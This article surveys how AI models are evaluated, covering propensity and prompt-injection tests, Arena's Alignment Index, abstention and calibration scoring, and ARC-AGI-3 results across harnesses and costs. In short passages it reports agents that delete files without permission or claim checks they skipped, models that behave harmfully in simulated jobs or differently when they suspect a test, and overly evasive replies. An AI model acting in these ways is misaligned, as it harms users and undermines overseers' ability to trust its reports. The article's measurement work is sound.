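Researchers have no standard way to measure propensity. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowd workers to compare pairs of chatbot replies. In some conversations, the workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. In others, they chose the more helpful one. These votes work well for training, but they rank replies without establishing whether either is acceptable. Evasive replies also usually win votes on harmlessness, so the method can favour excess caution, as a benchmark made only of harmful requests does.

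Developers soon learn to handle fixed prompts. OpenAI retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. In a prompt injection, a web page or document contains instructions meant to hijack the model.

Adaptive attacks last longer as a test because the attacker, which may be a person or a program, changes its approach after each reply. In its multi-turn jailbreak test, OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it resists every attempt within a given budget. If the attempts were independent, the calculation would be:

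chance of resisting n attempts = (1 − chance that one attempt succeeds)ⁿ

In a separate test of prompt injections, the average resistance to a single attempt rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of resisting 100 of them would rise from about 2% to 81%. Even the better model would have only a 12% chance of resisting 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, since a determined attacker learns from failures, but the example shows that a model with a per-attempt score near 100% can still be likely to fail at least once over many attempts.

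Simulated deployments test whether a model behaves harmfully when no attacker asks it to. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in fictional jobs with access to files and messages. An auditing program played out each scenario, and an LLM judge classified what the model did. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce interesting failures and often adjusted them to particular models, so a low failure rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a scenario that makes it fail.

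They ran each scenario 20 times per model and warned against ranking models by the results. Even a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 16%, by the formula they use for their 95% intervals. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, as some did in these simulations.

### Arena's Alignment Index

Evaluating models on records of real work largely avoids the problem of artificial scenarios. On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used AI agents. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and alignment improved from one generation to the next. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had skipped.

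According to IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* (2026), a report on Arena's new funding, the index focuses on actions the user didn't ask for, statements attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the initial ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

Arena (2026) describes how its general ranking of agents uses such sessions. It assigns a model to each session at random and estimates:

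effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across the models

Random assignment matters for safety because users might otherwise give their riskiest jobs to the model they trust most. That model would then have more chances to delete something important, and could look less safe than other models even if it was equally safe on the same jobs.

The general ranking relies partly on users' approval, complaints and corrections. This feedback is a poor way to detect false claims of completion, because a user who believes the claim has no reason to complain. To find these cases, a person or another model has to compare the agent's claims with the log of what it did.

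Real sessions are also unlikely to reveal rare disasters. If the 90,000 sessions were divided evenly, each model would have about 3,300, and a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions would have a 72% chance of never appearing for a given model. Most people in these sessions are trying to get work done, so the index also provides little evidence about how models respond to deliberate misuse. Evaluators still need adversarial tests for that.

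Arena has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. In January 2026, when it was still called LMArena, it announced that it sold evaluations to AI laboratories and that the laboratories it worked with included OpenAI, Google and xAI (LMArena, 2026). This is a good reason for outsiders to check a sample of the sessions, though it doesn't show that the ranking is biased.

It is also unclear how far the index measures something other than capability, since a more skilled agent has fewer occasions to claim falsely that it finished a task. Of two leaders on alignment, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, while GPT-6.1 Sol ranked only 13th in its strongest setting, though newer models had joined by then. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety evaluation report its correlation with capability. Arena has scores for 27 models, so it could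 do this using the same calculation.

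## Calibration: accuracy scores that reward guessing

Researchers call it *abstention* when a model declines a question because it doesn't know the answer. This differs from refusing a harmful request, which safety tests count. Most benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that introduced a research paper of the same name, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. This benchmark has 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's results. The last three apply a simple formula to them:

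score = percentage right − penalty × percentage wrong

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Out of every 100 questions, it gets 2 more right and 49 more wrong, so gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than 2 ÷ 49, or about 0.04, points. With a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer, both models score below 0, the score for abstaining on every question.

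OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. Accuracy measures only the first aim.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs a penalty. On average, answering earns:

expected score = confidence − (1 − confidence) × penalty

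Here "confidence" is the true chance of being right. The expected score is above zero when confidence is greater than penalty ÷ (1 + penalty). If we call this threshold t and solve for the penalty, we get:

penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to a penalty of 3, and 90% to a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with an 80% chance earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it.

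Without a penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so even a random guess is worth making. If the question is someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence threshold t and the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions. (Their text lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) An evaluator can create the same incentive to answer only when confidence exceeds t by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

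### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that right-or-wrong grading helps to explain why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and versions of a model. A version that guesses when unsure will look better than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains, so developers will tend to keep the one that guesses.

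If a developer adds one hallucination test to a long list of accuracy tests, a cautious model will still score lower on most of the list than a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations start in pretraining, when models learn to predict text, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The paper presents benchmark grading as a reason why further training fails to replace these errors with abstentions, not as their original source.

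*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of the paper, adds an experiment in which four models answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a consistency check. In the check, a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table shows each model's average score per question without and with the check.

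| Model | Accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check improved every score, whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty. Even without the check, stating the penalty raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, which means the model adjusted its answers to the rule.

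Instructions also affect accuracy when wrong answers aren't penalized. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it never to abstain, while Gemini's stayed at 71%. Claude's ordinary accuracy score therefore reflected both its knowledge and its willingness to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that the same instruction put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores give developers a reason to prefer guessing, but not how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored two points lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so at least one developer was willing to give up some accuracy to avoid many errors. To test whether accuracy scoring makes models hallucinate more, someone would have to train similar models towards benchmarks with different scoring rules and compare how often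 they hallucinate.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their proposal. Users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so a test that states a threshold differs from ordinary use. A model could abstain below the threshold on the test and still guess when a user doesn't state one. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining also has no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess 1837, but check the date".

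A third difficulty is choosing the penalty, because a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues argue that even an arbitrary penalty is fair if the prompt states it, because a model can then adapt, as students do in exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. This works only if the model can adapt, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty gives a model a single risk tolerance, regardless of what a particular user needs.

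### Measuring calibration

Penalties measure what a model does with its uncertainty. Other measures compare the confidence itself with the results. The most common is *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence, for example all those between 80% and 90%, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

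A model might answer 100 questions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 50% confidence. If 45 of the 60 are right, accuracy in that group is 75%, 15 points below the model's confidence. If 20 of the 40 are right, that group has no gap. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap by its share of the answers, so here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. The result depends partly on how the evaluator groups the answers, since overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a group that covers a wide range of confidence levels.

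The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score is computed without grouping answers by confidence, and overstating confidence makes it worse on average. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, stating 60% confidence gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, while stating 100% gives 0.40.

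The next table compares three imaginary models on 100 questions. When there is a penalty, each model answers only if its confidence is above the threshold.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 100% on every question | 35% on every question | 95% on 20 questions, 20% on 80 |
| Right when it answers everything | 80 | 35 | 35 (19 of the 20, 16 of the 80) |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
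| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Score with no penalty | 80 | 35 | 35 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −100 | 0 | 10 |

Model A is the most accurate but is badly calibrated. Models B and C are less accurate and perfectly calibrated, but only C's confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. B has the same confidence in every answer, so using confidence to decide when to abstain would make it answer every question or none. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes calibration from the ability to predict one's own failures, which C has and B lacks.

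Model A still scores higher when the penalty is 3, because it is right 80% of the time and the threshold is 75%. At a threshold of 90%, its overconfidence lowers its score. A buyer therefore can't choose a model from calibration scores alone.

Humanity's Last Exam asks models to state their confidence, but its main score is accuracy, so Kalai and colleagues list it among the nine benchmarks with right-or-wrong grading. A wrong answer earns zero on that score whether the model's stated confidence was 5% or 99%.

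### Three readings of the same uncertainty

Evaluators can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from the confidence stated in its output, or from whether it abstains. These methods can give different results for the same answer.

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in that option. Longer answers require combining the probabilities of many tokens. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) averages the log probabilities over the whole answer, then uses questions with known answers to find the cut-off below which the model should abstain. However, a correct answer may have a low probability because its wording is unusual.

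One way around this is a measure called P(True). The evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability the model gives the option for "yes". This still uses token probabilities, but they now concern whether the answer is true instead of how it is worded.

Stated confidence is simpler to collect, since the evaluator asks for a percentage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence was less well calibrated than confidence based on token probabilities in four models, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 compared with 0.03 to 0.11. The comparison favours the token probabilities, because the researchers had adjusted them to fit known results. Stated confidence helped to predict when the models would abstain even after the researchers accounted for the adjusted probabilities, so it contained some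 information that the probabilities lacked.

Training can change a model's calibration, and GPT-4 is a well-known example. In 2023, OpenAI published charts comparing the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy. The model was well calibrated after it had learned to predict text, but its probabilities matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining favours calibration. If a model consistently gave too much probability to some group of texts, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, which pretraining rewards. Reinforcement learning rewards good responses instead, so it doesn't favour calibration in this way.

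A similar change appears in smaller, more recent models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) followed four families of open models through their later training. Preference training raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. After Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single number, the models had about the same calibration error before and after preference training. Preference training had made their confidence more extreme, but it still separated right from wrong answers about as well as before.

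### Abstaining more without following the rule

A model can have usable information about its own uncertainty and still not act on it. Moon tested this on 12 versions of the four models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, by stating a threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Some prompts also included an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 factual questions.

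| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A model with stable beliefs should not abstain less often as the threshold rises, but these models did, slightly. The extra line in the prompt had a far larger effect than the threshold, which makes this another method effect. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might think the models were being cautious because of the stakes, when the stakes had little to do with it.

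Moon then showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct so that it didn't have to estimate this, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means that the threshold had no effect and 1 means that the model followed the rule exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

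An evaluator or developer can have a separate program, rather than the model, decide which questions to answer. Moon adjusted the P(True) values to match known results and had a program compare them with the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the program let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models decided for themselves, with the extra line in the prompt, they answered only 7% of the questions and earned a lower score. But the adjustment didn't always carry over to new questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of trivia questions, the program did worse at a threshold of 75% than it would have by abstaining on every question.

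Larger models respond better to a stated threshold, but they still answer too often. The four in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the consistency check they got so many answers wrong that all of them scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9. Models can also abstain too often. Moon cites work by Kumaran and others in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even though the threshold was only 10%.

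These failures make it seem less likely that a line in the prompt will stop models from guessing. Stated penalties are still useful in a test, because ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the failures. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether that rate changes with the threshold, and which questions the model answers.

A model can abstain and still make false claims in the same response. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist. Of 64 abstentions the researchers read, 11 (17.2%) contained false claims about related subjects. A grader that records only whether the model abstained would count all 64 as successes.

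### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, one part of Artificial Analysis' composite index, penalizes wrong answers and has been run on a large set of current models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A program built on an LLM wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes a question about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase.

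Models answer without access to the internet. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but the instruction that *Beyond Confidence* reproduces doesn't mention the size of the penalty. Another LLM grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. Two formulas turn these grades into scores:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

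The net score uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever a model is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model got right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest instead of abstaining. It is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are false. A model with 98 right answers, 2 wrong ones and no abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 2% of its answers were false.

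At the launch in November 2025, the most accurate models did not have the best net scores. The last two columns are calculated from rounded figures, except for Claude 4.1 Opus's net score, which is the published figure.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
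| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of the 36 models, and only two others scored above zero. Artificial Analysis noted in its announcement that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, but its accuracy was so low that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

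Scores have risen sharply in a year. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test can't explain the rise from 4.8. Training on the published questions probably doesn't explain it either, because 86 models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones.

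Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68%, but its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which is roughly 70% of those it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
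|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | about 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

The two models would tie at a penalty of about 0.5 points per wrong answer, so Fable is the better choice only when a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable also had the highest accuracy on the older version of the test, at 67%, but Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first on net score, with 44 to Fable's 43.

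Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in November, at 4%. It was not among the top three on net score, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right, and it left most of the others unanswered or only partly answered. That may be sensible for a model that can search the internet for answers it lacks. Without search, users would get few false answers but often no full answer.

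Abstaining too often makes a model less useful, and the hallucination rate doesn't measure this. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave accurate descriptions on 38.8% of the questions, so an accuracy score would have rated them equally. But Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%.

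## ARC-AGI: the same model at different costs and in different harnesses

A penalty, an extra line in the prompt or a different *harness* can change how a model answers. The harness is the software that controls a model's prompts, tools, memory and spending limit during a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one harness and 99.9% in another, and the higher-scoring run cost less.

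### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, has released three generations of ARC-AGI tests. In the first two, a model sees pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to discover what its moves do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while the best model at launch scored 0.37%.

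The ARC Prize Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore plots each score against the cost per task, which separates a system that finds the rule quickly from one that makes thousands of guesses. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the winning entry in its ARC-AGI-2 competition had scored 24% at $0.20 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20. The comparison is only rough because the two systems ran on different test sets.

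ARC-AGI-3 also includes a kind of efficiency in the score itself. The Decoder gives the formula for each level of a game:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The score counts only actions that change the game, so a model can think for any length of time without losing points. A model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 62.7%, so the score is not the share of games solved.

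Descriptions of the human baseline differ. The Decoder described it in March as the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median among the players who completed the level, which is easier to match. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The average could be that low even if every game was solved by someone, because different people may have solved different games.

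### Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table gives each run's score and cost on the semi-private games. The public can't see these games, but ARC Prize has to send them to the developers' servers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
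|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier reasoning they keep. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra selects and discards the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it uses *compaction*, which replaces older material with a shorter version.

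In the Standard harness, Astra wrote dense notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening one of the moving parts. Even with these notes and reasoning effort set to maximum, it scored 34 points lower than it did in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none.

ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once rather than average several runs, so differences of a point or two among the Provider Adapter scores may be chance. Chance may also explain part of the odd result that Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness. The best results in the two harnesses differ by 37 points, and the gap is much too consistent across the six settings to be due to chance. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, but every run in the table cost more than that.

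The Standard score measures Astra together with its own note-taking, and the Provider Adapter score measures it together with OpenAI's system for managing context, the text a model can see at one time. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such tools.

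### Which harness is fair?

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had complained about the official harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

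OpenAI argues that it trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and sells them with these settings, so a harness without the settings tests the models under conditions that most ChatGPT users never encounter. ARC Prize wants to use the same minimal interface for every developer's models, so that differences in scores come from the models. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface.

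Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would exclude harnesses built for the benchmark but allow general settings that any customer can use, as long as the developer reports the settings and the cost. The reason for excluding custom harnesses is that they can contain a person's solution. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's adapter contains nothing about the games, so its 99.9% did not come from a solution built into the harness.

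An identical interface also disadvantages some models more than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning, much as some models in HELM lost more than others under the same prompt format. The Standard score is still useful for comparing what models can do with only their own notes. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to someone who will use Astra through OpenAI's current tools.

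Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's claim that Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2% has a similar fault, because Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones.

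A developer can also raise its reported score slightly by choosing which effort setting to report. TNW reports that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra's score at maximum effort, 98.6%, and that the published page gave 99.99%. Choosing the best of six runs favours lucky runs, as choosing the best of many private versions did on Arena. The effect is small here because all six Provider Adapter scores are within about three points of one another.

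### Later models

The best models now score close to 100% with the Provider Adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results, gives scores in both harnesses for two of the models below and the Standard score for the third. The middle column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model.

| Model | ARC Prize's listed score | Standard harness | Difference |
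|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 |

Faisal says the listed scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini came from the Provider Adapter. Claude's listed score presumably did too, since it is far above Claude's Standard score. Faisal's site is not a strong source, but its two Provider Adapter scores match ARC Prize's own.

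GPT-6.2 Astra leads in one column and Claude in the other. The three models' listed scores are all close to the maximum and barely differ, while their Standard scores span 31 points. The Standard harness is therefore better for ranking them, though part of the spread may reflect how much each model normally depends on features the harness removes.

The listed scores can also mislead readers tracking progress. ARC Prize's table puts GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, the same mismatch TNW described. The table doesn't name the harness, though the foundation's detailed reports do.

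### What efficiency counts

HELM included efficiency among its seven metrics, but the term covers several quantities. These can change by different amounts, and some can change while the model stays the same.

| Quantity | Example from ARC-AGI-3 | What affects it besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Astra used 51.7% fewer per level than the human baseline | harness, effort setting |
| Tokens | 49% fewer with the Provider Adapter | harness, effort setting |
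| Time | about 3.66 times faster with the Provider Adapter | the same, plus hardware and how busy the servers are |
| Energy | about 0.03 kWh for a player's brain in a 90-minute session | the same, plus the design of the chips and data centre |
| Money | $18,817 instead of $40,705 at high effort | harness, effort setting and the seller's prices |

The savings in tokens and time cover only combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. If each token took the same time, halving the tokens would make a run only about twice as fast, so something else must explain the rest of the speedup.

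Action and token counts come closest to being properties of the model, provided that the harness and effort setting stay the same. Even then, token counts are hard to compare between developers, because each company's models divide text into tokens differently. Cost depends partly on the developer's pricing, because ARC Prize calculates it from public retail prices, not from what a run costs the developer. If OpenAI halved its prices, Astra's cost on the leaderboard would also halve, even though the model hadn't changed.

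The choice of quantity matters even more in comparisons with people. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. It also estimated the cost of the energy their brains used, at the price of electricity, as 0.067 cents per game. The payment per game attempted is about 19,000 times the energy cost. ARC Prize considers the energy figure a closer comparison with AI, but a retail token price also has to cover chips, buildings, staff and any profit, so comparing it with the energy cost of a brain makes people look cheaper than a like-for-like comparison would. To compare energy alone, ARC Prize would need to know how much electricity Astra used.

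### Comparing scores and costs together

A buyer who cares about both success and price may not need to combine them into one number. Suppose three agents attempt the same set of tasks:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $10.00 | $11.11 |
| B | 85% | $0.50 | $0.59 |
| C | 80% | $1.00 | $1.25 |

The last column is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved. B *dominates* C because it solves more tasks and costs less, so nobody who cares only about these two measures should choose C. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of agents that no other agent dominates, which here is A and B.

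B has by far the lowest cost per solved task, but that doesn't make it the right choice for everyone. The calculation treats a failure as costing only the price of the attempt. If a failure has further costs, such as a lost customer, the buyer can add them:

expected cost = cost per task + (1 − share solved) × cost of a failure

A's expected cost is $10 plus 10% of the cost of a failure, and B's is $0.50 plus 15% of it. They are equal when a failure costs $190. If a failure costs more than that, A has the lower expected cost.

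If the buyer can tell when B has failed, they can run it a second time on those tasks, which brings the average cost to $0.575 per task. If the two attempts are independent, they solve 97.75% of the tasks, and B with a retry dominates A. If B fails on the same tasks every time, retrying adds cost without solving any more of them.

Kapoor and colleagues found a real case of this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They compared elaborate coding agents with simple baselines on HumanEval. One baseline tried again, with a little more randomness, whenever its code failed the example tests supplied with the problem. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than this baseline, and another cost over 50 times as much. The models are old and HumanEval is now easy, but the comparison is still worth making because without a cheap baseline, an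 evaluator can't tell whether an agent's design helped or whether the agent only benefited from more attempts.

The same group later built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which reports accuracy and cost side by side. It covered 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. More reasoning effort added cost but lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons.

On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Astra's maximum effort setting had both the highest score and the lowest cost in the Standard harness, so it dominated the other five settings. This is probably because a model that thinks less makes more useless moves, and the customer pays for each of them. With the Provider Adapter, only maximum effort (98.6% for $17,332) and high effort (99.9% for $18,817) were on the frontier. Every Provider Adapter run also dominated every Standard run, so a customer with access to both would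 have no reason to choose the Standard harness, though an evaluator might.

A model can be on the frontier for one benchmark and far from it on another. TNW reports that at launch Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced, but cost 75% more per task. A buyer whose work resembled that index's tasks would have had little reason to upgrade, even if Astra played unfamiliar games well.

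### Price per token and price per task

Developers advertise a price per million tokens, but the bill for a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses:

cost of a task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Astra launched at 2.5 times the token price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its tasks on the Intelligence Index cost only 75% more. If the mix of input and output tokens was similar, Astra used about 30% fewer tokens (1.75 ÷ 2.5 = 0.7). In the ARC-AGI-3 table, token prices were the same for every run, but the most expensive run cost 2.9 times as much as the cheapest.

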